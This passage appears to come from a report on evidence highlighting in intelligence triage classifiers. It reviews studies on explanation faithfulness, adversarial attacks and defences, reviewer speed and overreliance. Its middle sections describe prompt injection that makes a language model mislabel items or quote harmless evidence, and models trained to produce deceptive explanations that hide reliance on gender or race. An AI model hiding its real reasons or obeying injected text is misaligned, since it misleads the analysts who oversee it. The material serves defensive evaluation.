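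Suppose a language model happens to score the centrifuge message exactly as the linear classifier does. The checks might then go as follows.

| What the model claims | What happens on a new run | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Without "tomorrow" there would be no flag | Probability 0.82, still flagged | False |
| "Centrifuge" and "shipment" were decisive | Probability 0.06 without them | Consistent |
| Blanking "shipment" and "invoice" removes all the evidence | Probability 0.77, still flagged | False |

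Madsen and colleagues found that no kind of explanation was the most faithful for every model. When the models judged whether a text was positive or negative, counterfactuals were more faithful for Llama 2, feature attributions for Mistral and redactions for Falcon 40B. The results also varied with the task. An agency that found one kind of explanation reliable would therefore need to retest it after changing the model or the type of item. The three models date from 2023, and these results don't show whether newer models explain themselves better or worse.

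These checks have some weaknesses. The new run must not include the earlier conversation, or the model could just match its earlier answer. A counterfactual can also be true but uninformative if the edit is too large. If the model replaces the whole centrifuge message with a birthday greeting, the flag will disappear, but nobody will learn what caused it. And a correct prediction about one edit doesn't mean that the explanation is complete. In the table above, the model named two words correctly but never mentioned the sender.

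A quotation contains no explicit prediction, so a tester has to supply one. A sensible test would run several versions of each flagged message through the model. The figures below are invented and describe 200 messages that a language model flagged, quoting one sentence from each.

| Version | Messages still flagged |
|---|---|
| Unchanged, run a second time | 194 |
| Without another sentence of similar length | 182 |
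| Without the quoted sentence | 150 |
| Quoted sentence alone, with a neutral sender | 70 |

The first row is needed because a language model may answer differently on a second run, so a few flags would disappear anyway. Removing the quoted sentence clears 32 more flags than removing a different sentence, which suggests that some quotations did influence the decision. However, 150 flags remain when the quotation is removed, and only 70 quotations are enough on their own to produce a flag. So in at least 80 messages, the quotation was neither necessary nor sufficient. It may still have raised the score a little, but an analyst who discarded one of those messages because the quoted sentence was harmless would probably have missed the main reason for the flag.

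### Legal experts and human-rights cases

None of these tests measures whether a professional would accept a faithful highlight as a good reason. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) examined both faithfulness and professional acceptance, using a classifier that predicted whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Earlier datasets had mislabelled many cases as non-violations, including cases the court had rejected without deciding them, so the researchers built a new dataset. They used 1,573 violations and 1,573 non-violations, and the classifier reached an F1 of 0.77.

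One study compared two ways of extracting passages. MaRC learns a mask for each document, adjusting it until the classifier can reach its verdict from the visible text but not from the hidden text, and the visible words form short continuous stretches. ISR runs seven scoring methods on the document, including LIME, attention, integrated gradients and random scoring, and tries passages of different lengths. It keeps the method and length that produce the passage whose removal changes the classifier's output most.

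Namazov and colleagues used normalised versions of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with a completely masked document as the baseline. Higher sufficiency is better in their version, unlike in *ERASER*. They also measured the classifier's accuracy on the extracted text alone and on the remaining text alone.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | F1 with extracted text only | F1 without extracted text |
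|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.31 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Attention | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.44 |

MaRC is well ahead on both measures of faithfulness, comprehensiveness and sufficiency, but its lead is less impressive because it adjusts its mask to meet almost the same criteria. ISR selects for something close to comprehensiveness. It does well on that measure but hardly better than random on sufficiency.

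The methods rank differently on the other measures. The classifier was nearly as accurate with only the words chosen by attention as with the full text. Namazov and colleagues also applied ROAR, partly because the methods extract different amounts of text. Attention did best on that test, and ISR did better than MaRC. A buyer who saw only one of these results could reasonably choose any of the three methods, depending on which result it was.

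In the human evaluation, one legal expert marked the important passages in ten cases, all of which had ended in a finding of violation. For each case, a second expert saw three sets of passages, from the first expert, MaRC and ISR, but not the rest of the document. The second expert judged whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was enough to infer one. ISR's passages failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven.

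Many of MaRC's extracts were barely readable. They included bits of dates, nouns without verbs, and phrases that stopped just before the important fact. The first expert had mostly chosen whole paragraphs or long continuous parts of them, and the second expert found these far more sufficient. The first expert's passages totaled 3,959 tokens, fewer than MaRC's 5,183.

Namazov and colleagues conclude that the model's reasons differ greatly from those of lawyers. But part of this difference may arise because the classifier relies on sensible facts that the extraction methods cut into useless pieces, especially since its network mixes information between neighbouring words. The expert's verdict doesn't show whether the reason was bad or a good reason was badly extracted. It also comes from one person judging ten cases.

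In triage, the result applies most directly to a queue that shows extracts without their context. An analyst who opens the message can read the important fact in its full sentence, even if the highlighting stops one word too soon.

The expert work cost thousands of euros, so Namazov and colleagues tested whether language models could replace the second expert. They gave the same 30 sets of passages to Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Gemma 2 and measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect. Without examples, Llama scored 0.40 on whether the passages were sufficient, Mixtral 0.22 and Gemma −0.03. On whether the passages supported the finding, the scores were 0.29, 0.03 and −0.23. Examples of the expert's judgments helped Gemma but lowered Llama's scores. The uncertainty is large with so few documents, and Llama's 0.40 has a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.71.

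The models sometimes agreed with each other much more than with the expert. In one version of the test, Mixtral and Gemma had a kappa of 0.87 with each other on sufficiency, but only about 0.2 with the expert. An agency that used one language model to check another's judgment of its highlights could be reassured by their agreement when both were wrong.

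## Tests with an adversary who wants to mislead the reviewer

The tests so far used texts from people who had no reason to mislead a classifier. Some targets of intelligence collection do have one, and they write the text that the classifier scores and the tool highlights.

### What a target can change and see

A target controls the wording and number of messages, and the device or service that carries them. The main limit is that the recipient still has to understand them. The target usually can't see the classifier, its scores, the highlights or the analyst's decision, so a target who rewords a message to avoid a flag doesn't find out whether it worked, except perhaps when the police seize a shipment.

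Most published experiments give the attacker more knowledge or access than a target would have. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) come closest to a target's position in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*. They added one sentence to each text without consulting the model, though they knew the correct answer for each text. In Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, the attacker can repeatedly submit altered versions and read both the scores and the highlights. Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, assume full access to the model, including its internal weights, as an insider or someone who has obtained a copy of the tool would have.

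All three tests used public text such as reviews, news and encyclopedia articles, and researchers played the attacker. The tests show that such attacks are possible, but they don't measure how often real intelligence targets try them or succeed.

### Escaping the flag

A sender can sometimes avoid a flag just by leaving out the telling word, such as "centrifuge" in the linear example. The invented email about valves is harder to hide because its score comes mostly from the device and the route, which rewording doesn't change.

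Chen and colleagues tested whether extra text can change a verdict. Their strongest attack added a fluent sentence that was related to the task but left the correct answer unchanged. The table gives accuracy before and after the attack for three BERT-based models. One reads the full text, and the other two select a passage first, as Lei and colleagues' model does.

| Task | Full text | First selecting model | Second selecting model |
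|---|---|---|---|
| Checking claims | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| Beer reviews | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
| Hotel reviews | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

On beer reviews, the full-text model did worse than a program that always gives the more common answer (68.9%). The selecting models did much better there because they usually left out the added sentence. On hotel reviews they did much worse. When the added sentence contained an adjective relevant to the rating, the first selecting model kept that adjective 98.5% of the time. On a question-answering task, the same model's F1 fell from 77.1 to 40.9 when the added sentence came first, but only to 72.1 when it came last.

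Adding random words or unrelated encyclopedia sentences to a message lowered accuracy by only one or two points. A target who doesn't know which features the classifier uses would have to guess which sentence would mislead it. The accuracy figures also combine false positives and false negatives, and a target cares about only one of these.

When an added sentence misleads a selecting model, the highlight can expose the trick because it includes that sentence. But this helps only if the item is still flagged.

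### Flooding the queue

An adversary can also waste analysts' time by sending harmless messages that get flagged. The experiments above don't measure this because they alter single items. Suppose someone adds 1,000 such messages to the invented queue of 1,079, of which 80 are relevant. Precision falls from 7.4% to 3.8%, and reading the queue takes 69 hours instead of 36. A team with only 36 hours, reading in random order, would reach about 42 of the 80 relevant messages.

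Even if highlights save 30 seconds an item, the larger queue still takes 52 hours. Ranking by score could make this worse, since decoys that an adversary has packed with suspicious terms would go to the top.

Decoys written from one template tend to have the same highlights, so a team can discard them in bulk. But the team could also discard a genuine message that contains the same phrase. Grouping messages by sender or route as well as by highlighted text would reduce this risk.

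### Keeping the flag and moving the highlight

A target who knows that a device is under surveillance may assume that an analyst will see its messages anyway. The target would then benefit if the tool highlighted something innocent, even if the message stayed flagged, though the target would rather escape the flag altogether.

Ivankay and colleagues replaced words with near-synonyms, changing up to 40% of a text, and kept only changes that did not alter the predicted class. They tested five datasets, six kinds of network and three sources of highlights: gradients, integrated gradients and attention. The attack lowered the correlation between the old and new highlights in every combination, and by much more than random synonyms did. With the two gradient methods, no network was clearly more resistant to the attack than the others. Attention in BERT and similar models seemed somewhat more stable,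 though less so in the later layers.

In one news item, replacing a few words lowered the correlation of the integrated-gradients scores to −0.07, while the probability of the predicted class fell only from 0.99 to 0.97. One of the replacements swapped one politician's name for another's. A sender who needs to be understood can't make that kind of change, even if it passes an automatic similarity check.

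Ivankay and colleagues also tried the attack with less access to the model. Changes designed for one model and highlighting method also disturbed others, though far less than changes designed for those others directly. A list of common replacements compiled beforehand worked without any queries to the model during the attack. A target could more realistically use these two versions, but building them still required similar models to practise on.

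Other studies from the same year had similar results. *Robustness of Explanation Methods for NLP Models* (Atmakuri, Chheda and colleagues, 2022) reports that small changes largely disturbed the explanation for up to 86% of the samples tested. *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers* (Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues, 2022) describes a stronger attack whose changes are also more fluent and harder to notice.

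Part of the reason is that many networks, as Sarpong and Commey explain, are made of flat pieces joined at edges. The output is continuous across an edge, but the gradient jumps. For example, an invented score might equal the larger of 3*a* + *b* and *a* + 3*b*, where *a* and *b* measure two passages. At *a* = 1.01 and *b* = 0.99, the score is 4.02 and the gradient is three times as large for *a* as for *b*. Swapping the two values leaves the score at 4.02 but gives *b* the larger gradient, so a tiny change moves the darkest colour from one passage to the other.

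A highlight can move and still be faithful. If a sender rewords "valves" in the invented email, the darkest word becomes "shipment", and this is correct because the model no longer receives "valves". In *Rethinking Robustness*, Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025) object that the usual tests largely ignore differences in the model's output, and so can attribute a weakness of the network to the highlighting method. In the news item, for example, the seemingly small fall from 0.99 to 0.97 triples the total probability that the model gives to all other classes.

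Zhang and colleagues attacked models that select a passage before deciding. They used the model's gradients to choose short strings of words, inserted them at several points in the text, and tested five designs on five datasets. On beer reviews, one design's accuracy fell only slightly, from 91.7% to 91.1%, but the overlap between its selected words and the evidence that people had marked fell from 38.6 to 26.9 on a 100-point scale. The design selected 51% of the inserted words. Handwritten sentences like those of Chen and colleagues lowered the same design's accuracy from 91.1% to 76.9% but hardly changed the overlap (38.3 to 37.0). A vendor who has tested only whether attacks change the verdict therefore can't claim that the highlights withstand them.

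The inserted strings were mostly gibberish, and the selectors often switched to selecting punctuation and other meaningless tokens, so an analyst would probably notice. Zhang and colleagues wanted to make users distrust the model, which is easier than persuading an analyst that a message is innocent. Neither they nor Ivankay and Girardi's team tested whether such an attack makes readers discard relevant items more often.

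### Text that influences a language model

A language model receives its instructions and the item as one stream of text. A sender can therefore try to include text that the model will treat as an instruction, which is called prompt injection. If this works, the model might label the item irrelevant, or flag it but quote a harmless sentence as the evidence. The classifiers in the experiments above don't follow instructions, so their error rates don't apply to this attack.

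Checking that a quotation exists doesn't help, because the harmless sentence really is in the message. A second language model that forms its own answer, like the verifier in Ahuja and colleagues' system, would read the same hostile text. Removing sentences and running the model again is more promising. If deleting one sentence turns "irrelevant" into "relevant", an analyst should look at that sentence. But this check takes a lot of computation, because it has to cover the unflagged items. With 32 copies of each of the 98,921 unflagged messages in the invented collection, it would take about 3.2 million runs.

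### A supplier who hides what the model uses

An agency that buys a classifier has a different problem, because the supplier can see everything and can train the model to produce innocent-looking highlights. *Deceptive AI Explanations* (2020) distinguishes deception in the model's decisions from deception in the method that explains them. A supplier who provides both the classifier and the highlighting tool can introduce either kind.

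Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models with a penalty for giving attention to certain words. One recurrent network had to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in data adjusted so that gender was a strong clue. It was right 93.3% of the time without gender words and 96.4% with them. The penalty cut the share of attention on gender words from 50.3% to 0.08%, and accuracy stayed at 96.4%. On a film-review task, however, the same kind of network lost about 16 percentage points of accuracy.

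The network could still use the gender words because it had passed their information to neighbouring words before the attention step. In a related task, Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on gender words to zero, and the network still answered correctly more than 99% of the time. A simpler network, which couldn't pass information between words, offset the small attention weights by enlarging the numbers that represented the gender words.

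Three graduate students then looked at 50 highlighted biographies from each version. They thought gender had influenced 66% of the predictions with the original attention and none with the manipulated attention. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the original ones, at 2.67 out of 4 compared with 3.00. Although three people is a small sample, they agreed almost perfectly.

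Deleting the gender words and rerunning the model would probably have exposed this trick. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) shows how a supplier could defeat that kind of test too. The altered copies that LIME and SHAP rely on look different from real data. Slack and colleagues built classifiers that detected the copies and used an irrelevant feature to classify them, but classified real records by race or gender alone.

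The tests used three sets of tabular records, on reoffending, crime in local communities, and credit. LIME ranked the irrelevant feature first for every record tested in the first two sets and for 91% in the third. The attack worked less well against SHAP. With one irrelevant feature, it displaced the real cause from first place in 84–100% of cases, depending on the dataset, and with two, in only 67–71%. The classifiers built to fool SHAP also agreed with the original biased model on only 75–91% of real records. Those built to fool LIME always agreed with that model, but they didn't fool SHAP.

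Slack and colleagues didn't test their attack on text, but it seems likely to work there too, because a model can easily recognise a message with random words missing. An inspector can get around the attack by comparing genuine messages that are nearly identical except for the sender or device. This works because the supplier's model has to treat genuine messages in its usual way to do what the supplier wants.

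### What defences gain and cost

Text normalisation converts unusual characters, spacing and spellings to a standard form before the classifier processes the item. It can undo disguises that rely on these, but not the near-synonyms that Ivankay and colleagues used, because those were ordinary words. It can also erase evidence, since a deliberate misspelling may be the most revealing thing in a message. An agency should therefore keep the original text and show the highlights on it.

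Some tools try to find the words an attacker has altered. *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)* (2025) ranked the words of online reviews by gradient, and the top 20 included over 80% of the changed words when an attacker had changed between one and six words. Ranking by attention found under 40% in the most heavily altered texts. A list of 20 words narrows the search in a long review, but it could include every word of a text message.

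*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers a mathematical guarantee of how well its highlights detect altered words. It works with classifiers that judge many random fragments of an item and combine the results. The guarantee weakens as the attacker changes more words and strengthens as the tool highlights more. Computing the highlights adds less than half a second, but the default setting uses 10,000 fragments per item, so the invented queue would need 10.8 million model calls. This is about twice as many as LIME with 5,000 copies.

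Chen and colleagues tested robust training, in which they inserted random encyclopedia sentences during training and taught the selector to ignore them. For one model that checked claims, this cut the loss of accuracy under attack from 8.8 to 3.9 points, while accuracy on ordinary texts fell only from 90.2% to 90.0%. The selector kept the true evidence and left out the hostile sentence in 63.5% of cases, up from 11.3%. On a second dataset, the loss fell only from 5.0 to 4.6 points. Training a selector on passages that people had marked didn't make it more robust, and on these tasks it increased the losses.

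Training that protects a model's verdict from attack may not protect its highlights. Zhang and colleagues trained one selecting design on attacked texts from two datasets and found no significant improvement in the stability of its selections. However, Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, found that ordinary training can make attributions more stable with negligible overhead. Attention weights often didn't benefit unless they replaced the usual attention formula, which an agency can't do to a finished product. A stable explanation also isn't necessarily faithful, and *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) points out that it doesn't guarantee that the model uses the right features.

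An agency can also compare several highlighting methods. Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025), in *SHLIME*, repeated Slack and colleagues' experiment on the reoffending data and multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combination withstood better detectors of altered copies than SHAP alone did, and it failed more gradually than LIME. However, they didn't design an attack against the combination, as a determined supplier would. Running both methods also takes roughly twice as much computation as running one. An alarm triggered by disagreement between the methods would go off constantly, because they often disagree on ordinary text even when nobody is trying to mislead the reviewer.

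People can also read a random sample of unflagged items, as lawyers do in document review. This is the only one of these defences that doesn't depend on a model. Suppose that senders in the invented collection learn to avoid the classifier, and 60 of the 80 relevant messages it used to catch now escape. The unflagged pile then holds 80 relevant messages instead of 20. A random sample of 1,000 takes 33 hours to read and has a 55% chance of including at least one of them, compared with 18% before. A team that repeats the sample every month has a fair chance of noticing the change within a few months, provided its readers can recognise a disguised message. The team would also be reading the private messages of many people who have nothing to do with any target.

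## Experiments on reading speed and relevance judgments

The tests described so far changed a message or a model and measured the result. To find out whether marking evidence saves reviewers time, researchers have to give people similar items with and without the marking, then compare both their speed and mistakes.

Most experiments of this kind use excerpts instead of highlights. An excerpt hides the rest of the item, so it can save more time than a highlight, but the reader cannot notice what it leaves out.

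### SUMMAC

In May 1998 the US government completed SUMMAC, an evaluation of 16 programs that summarise text. *The TIPSTER SUMMAC Text Summarization Evaluation* (Mani, House and colleagues, 1999) reports the results. Most of the programs produced extracts, which are summaries made of passages copied from the source. Fifty-one professional information analysts took part, and each spent about 16 to 20 hours on the work.

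The main task imitated an analyst going through search results. It used 20 topics with 50 newspaper articles each, and between a quarter and three-quarters of the articles on a topic were relevant. For each article, 21 analysts judged relevance after reading one of four versions: the full text, a summary of any length, a summary limited to 10% of the article, or the article's first 10%. They didn't know which version they were reading. The summarising programs were given the topic.

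| What the analyst read | Seconds per decision | Relevant articles found | Irrelevant articles accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 58.9 | 59% | 22% |
| Summary of any length | 33.1 | 56% | 22% |
| Summary limited to 10% | 19.8 | 44% | 18% |
| First 10% of the article | 23.2 | 31% | 13% |

(The percentages in the last two columns follow from the rounded shares of correct and incorrect decisions that Mani and colleagues give.)

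Summaries of any length nearly halved the decision time. F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.64, which was not statistically significant. Mani and colleagues overstate this result a little when they consider the value of summaries for this task definitively established. The test could only have detected a fall of about 0.10 or more, and the figures for full articles come from 20 decisions per analyst, compared with 480 for each kind of summary. Most of the extra mistakes with summaries were relevant articles that analysts missed, which in triage are usually worse than false alarms.

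Professionals missed 41% of the relevant articles even when they had the full text. Some of these misses are differences of opinion, because the answers they were scored against were other assessors' judgments. When 14 analysts judged the same full articles, pairs of them agreed on 69% of decisions, and all 14 agreed on only 17%.

The choice of summarising program affected how many relevant articles analysts found. They found 66% and 67% with summaries from the two best programs, and 46% with summaries from the worst. Precision was about 80% in all three cases. The two best programs kept 25% and 30% of the text on average, and their summaries were not the fastest to read.

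In a second task, 24 analysts sorted articles into five categories or "none of the above", using summaries produced without knowledge of the topic. The 10% summaries cut the time per decision from 43.1 to 25.5 seconds, while F1 fell from 0.50 to 0.43, again not a significant difference. The longer summaries saved no time, which suggests that an excerpt chosen without the reader's question in mind has to be very short to be useful.

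SUMMAC also measured how many answers to specific questions the summaries contained. The programs that preserved the most answers kept 35–40% of the text. A short extract may therefore be enough to decide whether an item is relevant, but not to write a report from.

### Sentences chosen to match a query

Tombros and Sanderson (1998), in *Advantages of Query Biased Summaries in Information Retrieval*, tested whether it helps to choose sentences that match the reader's query. Their program gave each sentence points for its position, for words from the title, and for clusters of frequent words. It then added a query score,

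(query terms in the sentence)² / (terms in the query).

For the query "centrifuge shipment Thursday", a sentence with two of the three terms scores 4/3 and a sentence with one scores 1/3. Squaring the number of matching terms favours sentences in which the terms occur together. The summary consisted of the highest-scoring sentences, up to 15% of the article and no more than five sentences.

The 20 participants, mostly postgraduate students, each worked on five queries. For each query, they had five minutes to mark the relevant articles in a list of 50 from the *Wall Street Journal*. Ten participants saw a query-biased summary of each article in the list. The other ten saw the title and first few sentences, which was typical of search engines at the time. Both groups could open the full text.

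| | Query-biased summaries | Title and first sentences | Title and first sentences, equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 65.6% | 49.8% | 48.0% |
| Precision | 55.3% | 44.3% | 44.6% |
| Articles examined per query | 22.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 |
| Share opened in full | 1.3% | 23.7% | 15.8% |

The last column comes from a later run. Other researchers had pointed out that the two groups saw different amounts of text, so Tombros and Sanderson repeated the comparison condition with as many sentences as the summaries had. The summaries' advantage in speed disappeared, but their advantage in accuracy remained, so the choice of sentences rather than their number helped people find more relevant articles.

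People with query-biased summaries were also less likely to raise a false alarm when the part of the list they examined contained no relevant article. They marked at least one article as relevant in four of eight such cases, while the comparison group did so in eight of nine. These numbers are tiny, but the situation resembles a triage queue, where most flags are false.

Some features of the test favoured the summaries. An article counted as relevant even if only a couple of its sentences were relevant, and those sentences would often contain the query terms. If a sender writes "the spare parts" instead of "centrifuge", the formula gives the phrase no points. The reader would then have to open the item to find the evidence, but the participants with summaries had almost stopped opening articles.

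### Paragraphs without the full document

Technology-assisted review often uses continuous active learning, in which the classifier learns from each decision and then presents the item it now ranks as most likely to be relevant. Zhang, Cormack and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Sentence-Level Relevance Feedback for High-Recall Information Retrieval*, simulated this process with single sentences in place of full documents. For the same number of decisions, the two approaches found about the same share of the relevant documents. No people took part, so the method saves time only under the weak assumption that a sentence takes less time to judge than a document.

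*Effective User Interaction for High-Recall Retrieval* (2018) reports an experiment with 50 people, and *Increasing the Efficiency of High-Recall Information Retrieval* (Zhang, 2019) describes it in more detail. The participants had one hour per topic to find as many relevant articles as they could among 1.8 million from the *New York Times*. The system showed them one paragraph from each article. In one version they had to judge relevance from the paragraph alone, and in another they could click to open the full article. Two further versions added a search engine. Each participant used all four versions on different topics, and each version covered all 50 topics.

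| Average per topic | Paragraph only | Full article available | Paragraph only, with search | Full article available, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles marked relevant | 97.9 | 58.3 | 65.4 | 51.4 |
| Of these, confirmed by NIST's assessors | 42.3 | 26.5 | 33.4 | 27.8 |
| Recall | 27% | 20% | 25% | 23% |

Without a search engine, people who could not open the article found 60% more confirmed relevant articles. They don't seem to have achieved this by lowering their standards, because assessors confirmed 43% of the articles they marked, compared with 45% for the other version. (Zhang counted any article that NIST's assessors had not judged as irrelevant, so the true shares are probably higher.)

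Of these experiments, this one is the closest to flagging a document and highlighting the evidence. The classifier scored every paragraph and selected articles by their highest-scoring paragraph, so participants read the text that got the article selected. MIL-BERT's highlights work in much the same way.

Everyone in the experiment saw the paragraph first, so it measures the effect of being able to read on rather than comparing excerpts with full documents in the usual sense. That option evidently took more time than it was worth. The time limit matters because nobody can get through 1.8 million articles in an hour, so checking one article left less time to find others. A reviewer with a short list and a whole week would have much less reason to avoid the full text.

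The search engine didn't help either. Participants with access to it marked fewer articles as relevant, and the average number confirmed as relevant fell from 34.4 to 30.6, though the second difference was not statistically significant.

### Why a highlight saves less than an excerpt

Highlighting leaves the rest of the item on the screen, and readers can ignore the highlights. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) tested explanations on professional social media moderators. The moderators often ignored generic explanations, which didn't affect their speed. Structured explanations reduced their decision time by 7.4%. The same reduction would cut the review time for the hypothetical queue of 1,079 flagged messages from 36 hours to about 33, which is useful but far less than the near-halving in SUMMAC.

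A simple model of visual search shows what the saving depends on. Suppose that an item has *n* sentences, one of which settles whether it is relevant, and that the tool highlights *k* of them. A reader checks one sentence at a time and stops at the decisive one. Let *v* be the probability that the decisive sentence is highlighted, and *t* the probability that the reader trusts the highlights enough to check them first. A reader who doesn't trust them goes through the sentences in an order unrelated to the highlights. The average number of sentences saved is then

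*t* × (*n*/2) × (*v* − *k*/*n*).

With 20 sentences and no highlights, the reader checks 10.5 on average. If the tool highlights four, the savings are as follows.

| Decisive sentence is highlighted | Reader always checks highlights first | Reader does so half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 7 sentences saved | 3.5 saved |
| 50% | 3 saved | 1.5 saved |
| 20% | None | None |
| 10% | 1 extra sentence | 0.5 extra |

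If the highlights include the decisive sentence only 20% of the time, they are no better than four sentences picked at random from the 20. Below 20%, they slow the reader down, and readers who distrust them do better. If readers ignore good highlights, as the moderators often ignored generic explanations, even a perfect tool saves no reading. Highlighting more text also reduces the benefit. A tool that highlights 14 of the 20 sentences saves the reader at most three sentences on average, even if the decisive one is always highlighted.

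Faithfulness doesn't appear in the formula, so a gain in speed is no evidence that a highlight shows what the classifier relied on.

The model also omits the most common case in triage, the false flag. If an item contains no decisive sentence, a careful reader has to check all 20 sentences, and the highlights save no time. They save time only if the reader stops after the four highlighted sentences. The reader then reads 4 sentences instead of 20 for each false flag, but misses every relevant item whose decisive sentence is not highlighted, which is one relevant item in ten when *v* is 90%.

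### Claims of much larger savings

Two recent systems combine marked evidence with a language model's judgment, and both report far larger savings than the moderators achieved.

*An Auditable Pipeline for Fuzzy Full-Text Screening in Systematic Reviews* (Mortezaagha and Rahgozar, 2025) describes a tool for deciding which medical articles belong in a systematic review, a study that collects all the research on a question. The tool splits each article into chunks of three to five sentences and highlights those that resemble the inclusion criteria more than the exclusion criteria. A language model gives a verdict and a reason for each highlighted chunk. In a pilot, the average review time per article fell from 20 minutes to under one minute.

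The pilot had three reviewers. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar give neither the number of articles nor the reviewers' error rate, so we can't tell how the faster decisions affected accuracy. A minute is too short to read a full medical article, so the reviewers must have judged the highlighted passages and the model's reasons. The pilot therefore compared reading an article with checking a model's assessment of it.

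The pilot also reports 91% agreement, but reviewers who all follow the tool will agree with it and with each other even when it is wrong. In Löfström, Löfström and Johansson (2018), *Interpretable Instance-Based Text Classification for Social Science Research Projects*, six experts commented on explanatory words, and their comments suggested that these can persuade people to accept an incorrect prediction.

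The tool may miss relevant articles. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar tested it separately on 16 articles that experts had marked for inclusion, and the tool marked only eight as meeting all four criteria. A reviewer who accepted its results would have excluded half the articles that belonged in the review. The test included no irrelevant articles, so it could not measure how many the tool would wrongly let through. Mortezaagha and Rahgozar acknowledge that explanations may anchor reviewers' judgments and call for studies that measure the effect on accuracy as well as speed.

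*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) reports a more useful result than time alone, because it also covers what reviewers found. It tests a system that helps people review scientific papers. The system extracts each claim with its page number and source passage, compares it with other publications and the paper's code, and sometimes runs the code. It then labels the claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, and links the label to the evidence. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers who used the system's reports found an average of 9.4 issues per paper, compared with 5.6 on their own, and spent 74.1% less time.

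Little of this gain can be credited to highlighting. The system had up to 60 minutes of its own for each paper, and it did much of the work that a reviewer would otherwise do. Reviewers given a list of possible flaws will naturally report more flaws, and the number reported is a good measure only if most of them are real. On 300 papers, the system identified 76.4% of the claims that annotators had marked as flawed or questionable, and labelled 6.8% of them as supported. Isolating the effect of the links to evidence would require a third group of reviewers with the same list of flaws but no links.

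### Whether the team can clear the queue

Suppose a team has to choose between full text and excerpts for the invented queue of 1,079 flagged messages, 80 of which are relevant. The speeds and detection rates here are also invented, but the trade-off is roughly the one in SUMMAC. Reviewers who read full messages take 120 seconds on each and recognise 95% of the relevant ones, so they find 76 in about 36 hours. Reviewers who read excerpts take 60 seconds on each and recognise 90%, so they find 72 in about 18 hours.

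If the team has 36 hours and every relevant message matters, full reading is better because it finds four more of them. With less time, the team won't reach the end of the queue. The table assumes that the team reads the messages in random order.

| Hours available | Relevant messages found by full reading | Found from excerpts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21 | 40 |
| 18 | 38 | 72 |
| 34 | 72 | 72 |
| 36 | 76 | 72 |

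Reviewers with less than 34 hours find more relevant messages by reading excerpts than by reading full text. When there is too little time to finish with either method, the number found depends on the detection rate divided by the time per item. Excerpts would then find more even if reviewers recognised only half of the relevant messages, because they read twice as many. The same calculation for SUMMAC gives about 23 relevant articles an hour from full text, 38 from summaries of any length and 49 from the 10% summaries, although the 10% summaries had a much lower detection rate than the other two.

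However, the number of relevant messages found per hour can be misleading, because it doesn't distinguish unread messages from discarded ones. After 18 hours of full reading, the team has missed 2 relevant messages and left about 40 in the unread half of the queue, where someone may still find them the next week. After 18 hours of reading excerpts, it has discarded 8 relevant messages, and probably nobody will look at them again. If new flags arrive faster than the team can read, it never gets to the backlog and the distinction hardly matters. GCHQ was in a similar position in 2014.

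Ranking can reverse the result. If the classifier's scores put all 80 relevant messages in the first half of the queue, a team that reads full messages in order of score reaches all 80 in 18 hours and identifies 76. A team that reads excerpts still identifies only 72. Covering more of the queue helps more when the ranking is worse.

A team with the full 36 hours can combine the two methods. It can go through all the excerpts in 18 hours and find 72 relevant messages. If it has accepted no irrelevant ones, 1,007 messages remain, including the 8 it missed. In the other 18 hours it can read about 540 of these in full. Even if it picks them at random and recognises 95% of the relevant ones it reads, it can expect to find 4 more, for a total of 76, the same as full reading. If reviewers can tell which excerpts were too short or vague to judge, and read those messages first, they will find more.

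## Experiments on reliance when the machine is wrong

Reviewers who work faster with highlights may be finding the evidence sooner or just agreeing with the machine more often. Researchers can't tell which from overall accuracy. If a classifier is right about 80% of items and people alone are right about 60%, people who accept every verdict will improve by 20 points without reading the items. Researchers therefore have to separate the items the machine got right from those it got wrong. Overreliance is accepting the machine's output when it is wrong.

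### Higher accuracy without better judgment

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. In each condition, 80 people judged 20 reviews apiece. A linear classifier was right on 87% of the same reviews. One condition coloured the ten words with the largest weights, in darker shades for larger weights.

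| What participants saw with the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The classifier's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the classifier is 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Highlights added more than ten percentage points to the effect of the verdict alone. Some of this came from the mere presence of colour. Participants followed the verdict 78.7% of the time with real highlights and 73.4% of the time when the tool coloured the same number of words at random, which was still significantly more often than with the verdict alone.

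We can estimate overreliance from these figures. Let *a* be the share of correct verdicts that participants accepted and *b* the share of wrong ones. There are only two possible answers, so rejecting a wrong verdict gives the right one. With real highlights,

verdicts followed = 0.87*a* + 0.13*b* = 0.787

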